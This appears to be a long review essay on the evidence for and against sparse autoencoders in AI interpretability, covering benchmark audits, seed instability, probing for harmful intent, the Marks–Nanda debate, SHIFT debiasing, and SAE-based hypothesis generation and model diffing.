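Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Korznikov and colleagues. Chanin's May 2026 audit of SAEBench comes closest. SAEBench is the standard collection of SAE tests and the source of the Korznikov team's methods. Chanin helped to create it, as did Nanda and two of his co-authors on the Google DeepMind post.

Chanin ran each test five times on one Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed. For single-latent probing, a comparison between single runs of two SAEs is reliable only if their scores differ by at least about 0.035. Korznikov's gap of 0.03 is smaller, although averaging over three runs reduces the noise. In a version of the test built on the 113 datasets from Kantamneni's study, a difference of only 0.004 was enough. This version was the most reliable metric in the audit and would be a better way to compare trained SAEs with random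 controls.

Next, Chanin checked some of the metrics against known features, using 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench. Probing scores generally rose with feature recovery (the rank correlation was between about 0.5 and 0.9 in most versions of the test). But they also hit a ceiling, and with 16 latents, almost every trained SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, even though recovery scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin couldn't check the interpretability and causal editing metrics this way, because they need real language.

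Two other SAEBench metrics failed badly. In some settings their scores fell as SAEs trained for longer, and on one of them a perfect SAE, built from the true features, scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Even the better metrics were poor at ranking similar SAEs. When Chanin trained four slight variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each, only 7 of 34 metrics could reliably separate the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction. Smith and colleagues had similarly been unable to tell whether their new penalty on high-frequency latents had made their SAEs better.

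### SAEs trained on random transformers

In January 2025, before Google DeepMind's announcement, two studies questioned what SAEs find. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) at the University of Bristol randomized the language model instead of the SAE. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced their weights with random numbers, and trained ordinary SAEs on the activations. A random transformer has learned nothing about language, so an SAE should find no learned concepts in it.

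The latents got autointerpretation scores similar to those from the trained model, especially in the larger models. As a further control, the team replaced each token's usual input to the trained model with fresh random noise, and scores fell to about chance. So the scoring method can detect a complete lack of structure, but it doesn't show whether any structure present came from training.

Random transformers preserve some structure from the text, because the same token always enters the model in the same form. Heap's team found that latents from random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens, at every depth. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as they would if they represented more abstract concepts. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* argues that this explains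 the similar scores, since a latent that is active on a single token is the easiest kind to describe. This seems right, and it means that two models can have similar average autointerpretation scores even when their latents represent very different things.

The paper's earlier title was *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. The current title identifies the metrics as the problem, which is closer to what the experiment shows.

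### Different seeds, different latents

If a model has one true set of features and SAEs find it, training an SAE twice should give much the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group. They trained SAEs on identical data in the same order, changing only the random initial weights. They then paired the latents of two SAEs to maximize average similarity, and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same latent in the other SAE.

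Two SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 latents each, shared only 42% of their latents, and SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When nine SAEs on Pythia were compared, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Many unshared latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and had a description score of 0.865, but the second SAE had no similar latent.

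A possible defense is that the model has far more features than either SAE has latents, so each run finds a different sample of real ones. But Paulo and Belrose found that larger SAEs overlapped less, whereas the simplest version of this idea would have them overlap more, since each would hold a larger share of the features. Overlap did increase with longer training, so some of the disagreement may come from latents that were not fully trained. ReLU SAEs also overlapped more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs had reported over 90% overlap.

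Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activation space, but not a complete list of the features a model uses. This counts against the hope for a complete list much more than against SAEs as a practical tool. They also learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, which may make those SAEs look more consistent than they would with different seeds.

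Later work suggests that the unshared latents are not just noise. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the latents that reappear across runs contribute most to reconstruction and to preserving the model's predictions. The unstable ones are mostly rare and respond to surface details of the text, but as a group they tend to occupy the same regions of activation space across runs. For example, two SAEs might describe the same plane with different pairs of axes, so that none of their latents match.

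If that is common, it favors methods that use many latents together over interpreting latents one at a time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, recommends reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction loss.

### New combinations of concepts

Google DeepMind had hoped that SAE probes would generalize better than linear probes. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) argues that under superposition both kinds of probe can fail when familiar concepts occur in new combinations.

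A small example shows why a linear probe fails. Take the three features from Shi's example, 120 degrees apart in a plane, each with a strength between 0 and 1. The task is to say whether feature 1 is stronger than 0.5. In training, feature 2 always appears together with either feature 1 or feature 3, but features 1 and 3 never appear together. A linear probe can solve this perfectly by computing

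score = z₁ − z₃

where z₁ and z₃ are the strengths of features 1 and 3. Whenever feature 1 is present in training, z₃ is zero and the score is exactly z₁. Whenever feature 3 is present, the score is negative and the probe correctly answers no. Now suppose features 1 and 3 appear together, with strengths 0.9 and 0.6. The score is 0.3, so the probe wrongly answers no. If both strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it will miss three quarters of the positive cases, despite having made no mistakes in training.

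If at most two features are active at once, each possible pair occupies its own third of the plane, so the activation still determines which pair is active and how strongly. Recovering this information from the plane takes a nonlinear method. A linear method needs more dimensions, and the gap grows with the number of active concepts. With a million possible concepts and 100 active at once, the paper estimates that nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000.

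In the team's experiments on artificial data with 50 to 10,000 features, SAE latents had no consistent advantage over raw activations on new combinations of features, even though SAEs are nonlinear. The task was solvable, since a slower algorithm that searches for a sparse solution separately for each activation was about 97% accurate at every size when the researchers gave it the true feature directions.

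Barin-Pacela's team then tested which part of the SAE was at fault. The main problem was that it had learned the wrong directions. Recovery barely improved when the team kept the SAE's decoder and replaced its encoder with the slower algorithm, even though Bricken and colleagues had knowingly accepted a weak encoder for speed. An older method of learning directions did much better with up to 500 features, reaching 92% on new combinations compared with 83% for a linear probe, but it also failed at larger sizes.

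The researchers also tested the older method on real activations from Gemma 2 2B, using eight text classification datasets. It averaged 95.8% accuracy, compared with 95.6% for a linear probe and 94.6% for a TopK SAE. These tests used familiar kinds of data because no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text from training. The failure on new combinations has therefore been shown only for artificial data.

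### How this bears on the harmful-intent result

Smith and colleagues had suggested, among other explanations for their negative results, that their SAE had learned the relevant concepts in a messy form or had missed some directions. The experiments on artificial data make both explanations more plausible, because the SAEs often failed to learn features that were known to be present. The seed results also show that one SAE can lack an interpretable latent that training with a different random seed would have found.

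These studies do not help determine whether harmful intent is a simple function of a few concepts. Barin-Pacela's team defined its labels by a single feature, so a simple function that fit them always existed. The studies also do not test whether the Google DeepMind team's sparse probes relied on spurious cues.

The linear probe's score of 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts is harder to reconcile with Barin-Pacela's account, which predicts that linear probes will fail on new combinations too. The OOD set contained new jailbreaks and new sources of prompts, but it may have included few combinations that would mislead a linear probe. Or Gemma may represent harmful intent in a direction that overlaps little with other active features. Training several SAEs on the same chat data from different seeds would test the missing-directions explanation more directly, because it would show whether the gap between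 sparse and linear probes depends on which latents a particular SAE learns.

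## The dispute over what the probing result shows

Soon after Google DeepMind's post appeared, four researchers argued on X about what the harmful-intent result meant. One of them, Sam Marks, copied the exchange below the post. All four had a stake in the matter. Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy had co-written the post. Marks worked at Anthropic, which had done much of the best-known SAE research. Tom McGrath, a former Google DeepMind researcher, had co-founded Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools.

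McGrath wrote that the decision confused him, perhaps because he and the team disagreed about what interpretability is for. He preferred to talk about "interpreter models" because he cared about the goal, not the details of the method. He was excited about unsupervised learning (learning without labels), which he called "the only way to actually learn something new".

The harmful-intent experiment doesn't test that claim, because the team chose the concept and labeled examples of it before training any probe. Nanda largely accepted this, but replied that people had originally hoped SAEs would find things nobody knew to look for, represent them crisply, and ideally break activations down completely. He still found the first hope promising, though weaker by itself, and said the team had tested the other two. But McGrath's "only way" is too strong, because people can also learn something new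 from a method that uses labels. Kantamneni's team found unexpected flaws in datasets by reading the texts that an ordinary linear probe scored highest.

### Would a perfect SAE have done better?

Marks denied that the experiment tested crispness or completeness. Even if an SAE split activations into understandable latents with nothing missing, he wrote, sparse probes on those latents might not generalize much better than dense ones. He thought the team had instead tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. He considered the arguments for that hypothesis somewhat weak but was glad that someone had tested it.

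He could be right, because a sparse probe can do badly even when the SAE is perfect. Suppose a perfect SAE has one latent for each of 40 concepts. Each concept is present in half of all prompts, independently of the others, and people label a prompt harmful if more than 20 are present. All the concepts matter equally, so a probe with five latents can use only an eighth of them. Its best possible AUROC is about 0.66. A dense probe that adds up all 40 could score 1.0, provided the concepts' directions don't interfere.

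In this simple form, the example doesn't match Google DeepMind's results. It predicts an AUROC of about 0.83 with 20 latents and a perfect score with 40, but the sparse probes nearly matched the linear probe on familiar data with only about five latents. Harmful intent in those datasets therefore can't have depended equally on 40 independent concepts.

A variant of this explanation fits better. Suppose the concepts tend to appear together in the training data. A sparse probe that used only five of them would then do almost perfectly on familiar prompts. If new prompts combined the concepts differently, those five would become a poor guide, while a dense probe that had spread its weight over all the concepts could keep working. If there were more than 50 concepts, even the team's largest sparse probes could be affected. This would produce the pattern the team saw, but nobody has tested whether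 it happened in Gemma.

Smith and colleagues had listed something similar among their own explanations, so they and Marks disagreed mainly about what to conclude from that possibility. However, Marks's argument doesn't cover one of Smith and colleagues' results. A dense probe on the SAE's reconstructions also lost accuracy on unfamiliar prompts, even though it could draw on any number of latents. The real SAEs had therefore discarded information that the task needed, whatever a perfect SAE would have done.

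Barin-Pacela and colleagues' experiment on artificial data partly tests whether a perfect SAE would help a probe. Supplying the true feature directions made new combinations of features easy to classify, so a perfect dictionary can help. But the label depended on a single feature, and the classifier could use all the recovered features. The result is compatible with Marks's claim, which was only that a perfect SAE *might* not help a sparse probe. Repeating the experiment with labels that depend on one, five or 40 features, and with a limit on the number of latents, would test his claim much more directly.

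### A verdict on SAEs or on interpretability

Marks also thought that some of the evidence should lower people's confidence in interpretability as a whole, and not just in SAEs. He distinguished several cases:

- If SAEs reconstruct activations poorly or have messy latents, that is a problem with SAEs.
- If an obvious method from outside interpretability beats SAEs on a task, interpretability is less necessary than people thought.
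- If someone finds a simple method that matches an earlier SAE success, the success was less impressive than it looked. How far this counts against interpretability in general depends on whether the simple method is itself a form of interpretability.

Marks wrote that a probe shouldn't count as interpretability if researchers use it only as a classifier and never do anything with the direction it finds. By this standard, DeepMind's linear probe wasn't an interpretability method, and the harmful-intent result would mainly show that the task didn't need interpretability.

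The linear probe scored 0.999, so no method could have beaten it by a noticeable margin, and the task was poorly suited to showing an advantage. But an SAE probe could have matched the linear probe, and it didn't. The result is also weak evidence about interpretability methods that nobody tried on the task.

Nanda replied that the harmful-intent test was only one of several reasons his views had changed. He added that if people justify SAEs on practical grounds, SAEs should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. This is a good reply as far as practical use goes, because someone who needs a harmful-intent detector has no reason to use the worse method, whether the SAE, the sparsity limit or the concept made it worse.

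His other argument, that a large gap implies the SAE missed the right concepts, is weaker. In the 40-concept example, the gap is large even though the SAE has found every concept. Nanda allowed for something like this when he wrote that harmful intent might not be a "true concept" for the model. But in that case, the gap can't show that the SAE failed to represent the concepts the model does use.

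Marks also said he was disappointed by the field's choice of applications, because researchers often picked tasks where interpretability had no realistic chance of being especially useful. Nanda agreed that the choices could be much better and asked for suggestions.

Conmy drew a broader conclusion than the post he had co-written, though he offered no new evidence about SAEs. He agreed with most of what Marks said and wrote that he had become less confident in interpretability more broadly. Since the project's first experiments he had done little mechanistic interpretability, working instead on evaluations and other research on model internals. He still thought SAEs had underperformed relative to the field's investment in them. Anthropic had just published work with cross-layer transcoders, which are relatives of the SAE. He called it exciting but saw "a lot of ifs" before such methods would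 directly improve safety in ways other methods couldn't.

A commenter on the post who seems to have been on the team compared SAEs to clustering algorithms. The commenter wrote that such methods can give a useful first impression but often leave things out or draw boundaries in odd places, and that a method with labels will probably do better once a researcher has a hypothesis. The commenter also largely agreed with Marks's broader point that researchers can often explain a model's behavior well enough today from its inputs and outputs alone, but still thought interpretability worthwhile because that may stop being true for future models.

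### When the model's concept isn't the labelers' concept

Another commenter objected that the experiment began with a human concept and then looked for it in the model. The model might instead have a slightly different concept, which the commenter called "schmarmful intent". An SAE with a latent that matched this concept exactly would have succeeded, but the predictions of a probe on that latent would still differ from the labels.

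The commenter imagined a correlation of 0.98 between the model's concept and the human-labeled one. If each applies to half of all prompts, they disagree on 1% of them. A perfect detector of the model's concept would then have an AUROC of 0.99 on the human labels, with about ten times as many ranking errors as the linear probe made. The linear probe can do better because it is fitted to the human labels and can use other directions to correct for the difference between the two concepts.

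The objection is a good reason not to treat the probing score as a measure of whether SAEs find a model's features. It is a much weaker defense of using SAEs for monitoring, because a company that wants to catch harmful requests cares about its own definition of harm rather than the model's. The commenter compared this to a general whose foreign troops have a slightly different idea of honor. Understanding their idea helps the general predict their behavior, but it doesn't make them fight honorably in the general's sense.

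The commenter suggested testing whether SAEs can predict the model's own behavior, such as whether it will refuse after reading part of a prompt. Smith's team had deliberately kept its labels separate from refusal. That made sense for a detector of user intent, but it meant the experiment couldn't show how well SAE latents capture the concepts behind the model's decisions.

### Removing a bias without labels for it

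Marks thought SAEs had better prospects on tasks where researchers lack the data to isolate what they want to detect or remove. He guessed that only about 35% of interpretability's expected value comes from discovering problems nobody anticipated. He thought most of the rest comes from overseeing a model's reasoning when no available data separates good reasoning from bad. For example, it might be hard to distinguish a model that reports what it believes from one that reports what it thinks a person believes. Researchers can't use labels to distinguish the two if they give the same answers on all the available questions.

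His main example was SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), a method he and colleagues introduced in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). They tested it on short professional biographies, where the task was to tell professors from nurses. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so a classifier could learn gender instead of profession. The test data had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

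SHIFT works in four steps:

1. Train a classifier on the biased data and calculate which SAE latents affect its answers most.
2. Have a person inspect those latents and decide which are irrelevant to profession.
3. Set the irrelevant latents to zero.
4. If desired, retrain the classifier on the same biased data with those latents still off.

The person only has to recognize that a latent for "she" or "Mr." is irrelevant to profession, so nobody has to supply biographies in which gender doesn't predict profession. SHIFT with retraining raised the classifier's accuracy on the balanced test data from 63% to 93%, about the same as a classifier trained on balanced data. Without retraining, switching off the latents the person chose worked as well as switching off the 55 latents found, using labels, to matter most for gender.

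A forum post called *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* weakened this result considerably. Its main author, whom Marks calls Tim, simply deleted pronouns and titles such as "Mr." from the biographies and trained an ordinary probe on what was left. The post also tested which of SHIFT's latents did the work, using the same small model, Pythia-70M:

| Method | Accuracy on balanced data | Accuracy on worst group |
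|---|---|---|
| Switch off all 55 chosen latents, no retraining | 88.5% | 76% |
| Switch off only the 10 at the model's input | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Switch off only the other 45 | 84% | 58.5% |
| Delete gendered words, probe at layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |

The latents at the model's input can respond only to individual tokens, because the model hasn't yet combined information from different tokens. Removing ten of them helped more than removing the other 45 combined, which suggests that SHIFT was largely deleting gendered words indirectly. On a different model, a probe on the input embeddings alone reached 92.7% after gendered words were deleted, so the task hardly needed a language model.

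The comparison is less one-sided than it looks in the table, though. At layer 4, which Marks and colleagues had used, deleting words gave only 86.5%, compared with 93% for SHIFT with retraining. Someone with only the biased data would have had no obvious way to know that layer 1 was better. The post also concluded only that the biographies were a poor test of SHIFT, not that SHIFT was a bad method.

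Marks accepted the criticism. He replied that SHIFT might work here only because it amounts to deleting gendered words, in which case it could fail wherever deletion fails. He saw "very weak evidence" that it would work more generally, and thought only tests on other tasks could show whether it does. But he noted that SHIFT can reveal a bias nobody has noticed, whereas deleting words requires knowing what to delete. He also maintained that the idea behind SHIFT was sound, though the test had been too easy.

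Later work hasn't settled it. The standard SAE benchmark includes an automated version of SHIFT, which *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes. It scores how much of the lost accuracy an SAE recovers:

score = (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_balanced − A_biased)

Here A_biased is the original classifier's accuracy, A_ablated is its accuracy with the chosen latents turned off, and A_balanced is the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data. SHIFT's result without retraining would score (88.5 − 63) / (93 − 63) = 0.85. But the benchmark chooses latents using a probe trained on labels for the unwanted property, such as gender. SHIFT was meant to work without those labels, so a high score doesn't support Marks's main claim. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the biographies to compare methods, and its six baselines don't include deleting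 gendered words.

Marks had also said that, as far as he knew, only one other technique could remove a known bias without data that isolates the bias: the concept bottleneck network, which makes its decisions through a layer of named concepts. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes another candidate. The method looks for the directions in which fine-tuning changed a model's weights most, and a person can then judge whether they represent a bias worth removing. It needs neither an SAE nor labels for the bias. Its theoretical guarantee holds only under certain assumptions, including that the bias isn't a natural part of the task. If the method works well in practice, it would weaken the case for SAEs more than the case for interpretability, since it too depends on people inspecting a model's internals.

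One commenter doubted that the problem would arise often, because people willing to put a lot of effort into interpretability could instead put it into collecting better data. This is clearly right for gender and profession. It is less convincing for Marks's example of a model that reports what people believe, because people can't easily label the answers to questions they can't answer correctly.

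Marks thought it was a fair test of interpretability to have people use their understanding of latents to decide which to keep, but not to train probes that simply use few latents. Smith's team had come close to such a test when it used latents to find and remove false cues from its data, and its sparse probes still performed worse than the other kind. But removing the cues helped both kinds of probe, so this wasn't quite the test Marks had in mind.

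### The result as a case against mechanistic interpretability

The result reached a wider audience on May 15, 2025, when Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) used it in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* to argue that the whole approach had failed. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and helped develop representation engineering, the alternative that the essay recommends. Its practitioners look for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons and change those patterns to control a model.

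The essay exists in two versions that describe Google DeepMind's decision differently, one in a newsletter and one on the website of AI Frontiers, the publication that carried it:

| Source | What Google DeepMind deprioritized |
|---|---|
| Essay, newsletter version | "its work on mechanistic interpretability" |
| Essay, website version | "work on sparse autoencoders" |
| Smith and colleagues' post | "fundamental SAE research for the moment" |

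The newsletter version is wrong, because Smith and colleagues planned to keep doing interpretability research and called interpreting the concepts in a model's activations "a crucial problem". The website version is much more accurate, but it omits that the decision was provisional and that the team would keep using SAEs as a tool. Both versions correctly report that SAEs did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

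SAEs are one of several examples in the essay. Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite methods for interpreting image classifiers, a neuron in the language model BERT whose apparent meaning changed with the dataset, and a months-long study of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla model that gave only a partial explanation. They conclude that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent" and that the field should get fewer resources, though they don't ask researchers to stop altogether. This conclusion is much broader than that of the DeepMind researchers, who speculated that the field had somewhat overinvested in SAEs.

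Hendrycks and Hiscott also give a general reason to expect failure. A large model takes up terabytes, and they doubt that anyone could reduce its behavior to a paragraph without losing the unusual cases that matter most for safety. The 40-concept example shows the same problem on a small scale, since a description that mentions five concepts leaves out the other 35. But the linear probe is also a drastic simplification, a single direction of a few thousand numbers, and it worked on almost all the unfamiliar prompts. A short description can evidently be good enough for one task, even if none covers the whole model.

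Marks's argument partly supports the essay, because he too thought that losing to simple baselines should lower confidence in interpretability generally. But he drew this conclusion about tasks where good baselines exist, and he still expected interpretability to help where they don't, a possibility the essay doesn't address.

In a forum discussion titled *SAE vs. RepE*, the original poster asked why the two approaches had to be rivals. The poster cited Anthropic's experiments, which changed a model's answers by turning features up or down, as evidence that SAEs were on the right track. In one experiment, researchers replaced a model's "Texas" features with "China" features. A commenter noted that the researchers had multiplied the Texas features by −2 instead of switching them off, and took this as a sign that the features hadn't separated the concepts cleanly. The commenter still wanted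 research on SAEs to continue, particularly on their known flaws and on comparisons with strong baselines, but had little interest in more papers that apply SAEs to a new problem without a baseline.

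## Using SAEs to find concepts nobody specified

The most developed attempt to reconcile the good and bad results for SAEs is a position paper that Peng and colleagues released in June 2025 and published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They argue that SAEs do badly for acting on concepts chosen in advance but are powerful tools for discovering which concepts matter. McGrath had said something similar on X, and Smith and colleagues had also been more hopeful about using SAEs for exploration than for detection.

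In probing, steering and unlearning, the researcher starts with a chosen concept, for example when testing whether a text mentions dogs or trying to make a model less sycophantic. In the successes that Peng's team describes, the researcher is looking for the concept, such as what makes people click on a headline or what a model represents while it adds two numbers. An "unknown" concept here can be a familiar one whose role the researcher doesn't know. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that it attracts clicks.

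The sorting rests on few cases. The negative results come from two large evaluations, by Kantamneni's and Wu's teams, and the unlearning study by Farrell's team. There are two main positive examples, one of them by the same five researchers at Cornell and UC Berkeley. They acknowledge exceptions, such as the steering results of Arad and colleagues, and don't claim that SAEs are useless for known concepts.

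Peng and colleagues describe Google DeepMind's decision as a response to the papers by Kantamneni's and Wu's teams. They omit the harmful-intent experiment that the Google DeepMind team ran and also cited. The omission doesn't weaken their argument, because harmful intent was another concept that researchers had chosen in advance.

### Why discovery might suit SAEs better

Peng's team attributes the poor probing results to the information that an SAE loses. Because an SAE computes its latents z from the activation h alone, it follows for any label y that

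I(y; z) ≤ I(y; h)

where I(y; z) measures how much knowing z reduces uncertainty about y. The same limit applies to the reconstruction.

This is correct, but the inequality limits only the best possible classifier, not a linear probe fitted to a few hundred examples. An SAE's encoder is nonlinear, so it could make a concept easier for a linear classifier to learn even while discarding information. Kantamneni's team had to test SAE probes on scarce and mislabeled data to find out whether this happens. The inequality also applies to discovery, because nobody can use an SAE to find a concept it has discarded. So it can't explain why SAEs would do worse than other methods at one kind of task and better at the other.

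Their argument about errors is better. Suppose a latent for protests is inactive on a third of the headlines about protests. A detector built on it will miss those headlines. In discovery, the latent only has to suggest the idea of protest. The researcher can then have a language model label every headline and check whether the ones about protests get more clicks. The gaps in the latent don't affect this test, which would make feature absorption much less harmful.

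However, this check works only for concepts that appear among the SAE's latents. If no latent corresponds to the concept that matters, the researcher gets no sign that it is missing. This could happen often, since Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained from different seeds shared less than half of their latents.

### Generating hypotheses about text

The position paper's first positive example is HypotheSAEs, a method from Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. One of their datasets comes from the website Upworthy, which showed random groups of readers different headlines for the same article and recorded the clicks. The method works as follows:

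1. Turn each headline into a text embedding, a single list of 1,536 numbers that represents the whole text, and train a small TopK SAE on the embeddings.
2. Fit a regression that predicts clicks from the latents, with an L1 penalty on its weights. Adjust the penalty until exactly 20 latents have nonzero weights.
3. For each of these latents, show GPT-4o ten texts where it is strongly active and ten where it is weakly active, and ask what distinguishes them. Repeat this and keep the description that best predicts the latent's activity on other texts.
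4. Have a cheaper model label new headlines for each described concept, and test whether those labels predict clicks.

The method trains the SAE without the clicks and uses them only in the second step. It uses the SAE to analyze a collection of texts, not to explain the model that produced the embeddings, so it could work well even if the latents don't match any features that a model uses.

Movva and colleagues justify the move from latents to descriptions with an inequality. Let S(Z) be the difference in average outcome between texts where the latent is active and texts where it isn't, with outcomes between 0 and 1. Let S(C) be the same difference between texts that contain the described concept and texts that don't. Then

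S(C) ≥ S(Z) − δ

δ = (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(P(concept absent), P(latent inactive))

Precision and recall measure how well the description matches the latent. Suppose S(Z) is 0.15, precision and recall are both 0.9, and the concept and the latent are each absent from 90% of texts. Then δ is about 0.11, and the inequality guarantees a difference of only 0.04. The significant differences the team found for headlines were between 0.09 and 0.26, so the guarantee is often weak. The results are credible mainly because the fourth step tests the descriptions themselves on new texts.

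The team compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods. BERTopic groups the embeddings into clusters and has a language model name them. HypoGeniC shows a language model labeled examples and asks it for hypotheses. NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome and has a language model describe the network's units. Each method proposed 20 hypotheses per dataset, and the table shows how many still predicted the outcome on new texts when the researchers tested all 20 together:

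| Method | Headlines (clicks) | Yelp reviews (rating) | Congressional speeches (party) | Cost for the speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | $1.29 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | $11.02 |

Testing the hypotheses together penalizes methods that produce the same idea several times. On the Yelp reviews, HypoGeniC's hypotheses predicted ratings slightly better overall, but the strongest ones nearly restated the task. One was that unhappy customers express disappointment with the experience. HypotheSAEs found more specific complaints, such as food poisoning or dishonest business practices.

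Movva's team also selected coordinates of the embedding directly, without the SAE, and got worse hypotheses. This is good evidence that the SAE itself helped, because the rest of the procedure stayed the same. The advantage over clustering was smaller in three tests with known answers, where the researchers defined the outcome by a few topics of Wikipedia articles or bills. HypotheSAEs recovered the topics with average F1 scores of 0.58, 0.47 and 0.67, compared with 0.48, 0.40 and 0.65 for BERTopic.

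### A hypothesis that was significant but misleading

One of the strongest predictors of party that HypotheSAEs found in the congressional speeches was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", which Republicans used more often. In *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, Sengupta, S I and colleagues (2026) showed that this was because the majority party uses the phrase more, and 95% of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority. Once they controlled for the session, the phrase no longer predicted party, and in sessions with a Democratic majority, Democrats used it more often.

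Peng and colleagues are right that direct labeling catches unreliable latents, but it doesn't catch misleading correlations. Labeling the speeches directly could not have caught this mistake, because the description was accurate and the correlation was real. The problem isn't specific to SAEs, since BERTopic proposed nearly the same hypothesis.

Other researchers have built on the method in ways that may help. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) changes the second step so that it selects latents while controlling for other variables. The researcher still has to think of the right variables, which is hard for the same reason that discovery is hard. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) uses SAEs already trained on other text, and tests the many hypotheses they supply with statistical methods designed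 for testing many at once. These papers show that social scientists are interested in SAEs, but they don't show that SAEs find more than the alternatives do.

### Can a language model do it without an SAE?

Peng's team argues that the simple methods that beat SAEs at detection and steering are less suited to listing unknown concepts. But a language model can also read a set of texts and propose concepts, and several later studies compared this approach with SAEs.

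Sengupta and colleagues found that HypotheSAEs did worse than prompting on five tasks from the HypoBench benchmark. Predictions based on its hypotheses were about 70% accurate on average, compared with 77% for HypoGeniC and 81% for the team's own method, in which one language-model agent proposes hypotheses and another tests them. But these tasks have fewer than 1,000 examples each, which isn't much for training an SAE. On 40,000 congressional speeches, HypotheSAEs slightly outperformed HypoGeniC, 73.9% to 72.6%.

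Accuracy is also a questionable measure of discovery here. Without any hypotheses, GPT-4o averaged 72% on the five tasks, higher than HypotheSAEs. A model that can already do a task may predict well even if the hypotheses in its prompt are uninformative.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, reported a clearer success. They passed texts through Llama 3.3 70B and an SAE with about 65,000 latents, then recorded each latent's highest value in each text. To compare two sets of texts, such as the answers of two chatbots, they looked for latents active in many more texts from one set than the other. A language model then summarized the top latents as hypotheses about how the sets differed, and another judged how often each hypothesis held.

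The SAE found larger differences on average than two methods that used only language models. One difference it found was that Grok-4 asks about or clarifies ambiguous questions more often than nine other leading models. The language-model methods cost two to eight times as much as the SAE, partly because the SAE's latent values for a text can be reused in every later comparison.

Jiang's team also planted unusual combinations, such as Croatian text full of emojis, in ten texts and mixed them with 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method recovered the combinations, but whether a language model found them when given the whole collection depended on the order of the texts. This is some of the best evidence for Peng's claim, because the researchers knew which combinations were there and the method was given no information about them. The result is plausible because a computer can easily count how often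 every pair of latents occurs together, while a language model has to detect a rare pattern as it reads.

Two months later, however, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, found no overall advantage for SAEs at comparing models. They objected to the main measure in Jiang's study, the difference in how often a behavior occurs, because it mixes how common a behavior is with how reliably it distinguishes the models. If a behavior appears in 10% of pairs of answers, always in the expected model's answer, the difference is 10 percentage points. If it applies to every pair but points to the expected model only 55% of the time, the difference is also 10 points (55 − 45), although using it to tell the models apart is barely better than guessing.

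Kempf's team therefore measured frequency and accuracy separately, on prompts that neither method had used to form its hypotheses. It also had language models rate how interesting and how abstract each hypothesis was. The improved language-model method listed differences between individual pairs of answers, grouped similar ones and summarized each group. The two methods came out about equal on accuracy, frequency and interest, and the language model's hypotheses were more abstract:

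| Comparison | Language-model method | SAE method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, before and after training on risky financial advice | Found harmful advice, factual errors and much shorter answers (68 tokens instead of 496) | Found harmful advice and a taste for aggressive, high-growth strategies |
| Gemma 2 9B, before and after training to assume the user is a woman | Missed the assumption | Missed the assumption |
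| Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | "Uses tables to present organized and structured information" | More pipe and hyphen characters; more mathematical notation |

Both methods missed the assumption about gender because it hardly ever affected the answers. The SAE was applied to those answers through a separate model, so the experiment did not test an SAE trained on the activations of the model with the hidden assumption. Kempf and colleagues think access to that model's internals could plausibly have revealed the assumption. If so, the strongest argument for interpretability in this setting would be that it can reveal behavior that has not yet shown up in the output, but most of the evidence for SAEs as discovery tools comes from analyzing text.

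Neither study is independent of Google DeepMind's post. Lewis Smith and Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the post, also worked on Jiang's study, and Nanda and Arthur Conmy worked on Kempf's. But since one result favors SAEs and the other doesn't, it's hard to see a consistent bias. The cost advantage may also still hold, because two equally good methods can differ a lot in price.

### Tracing a model's internal steps

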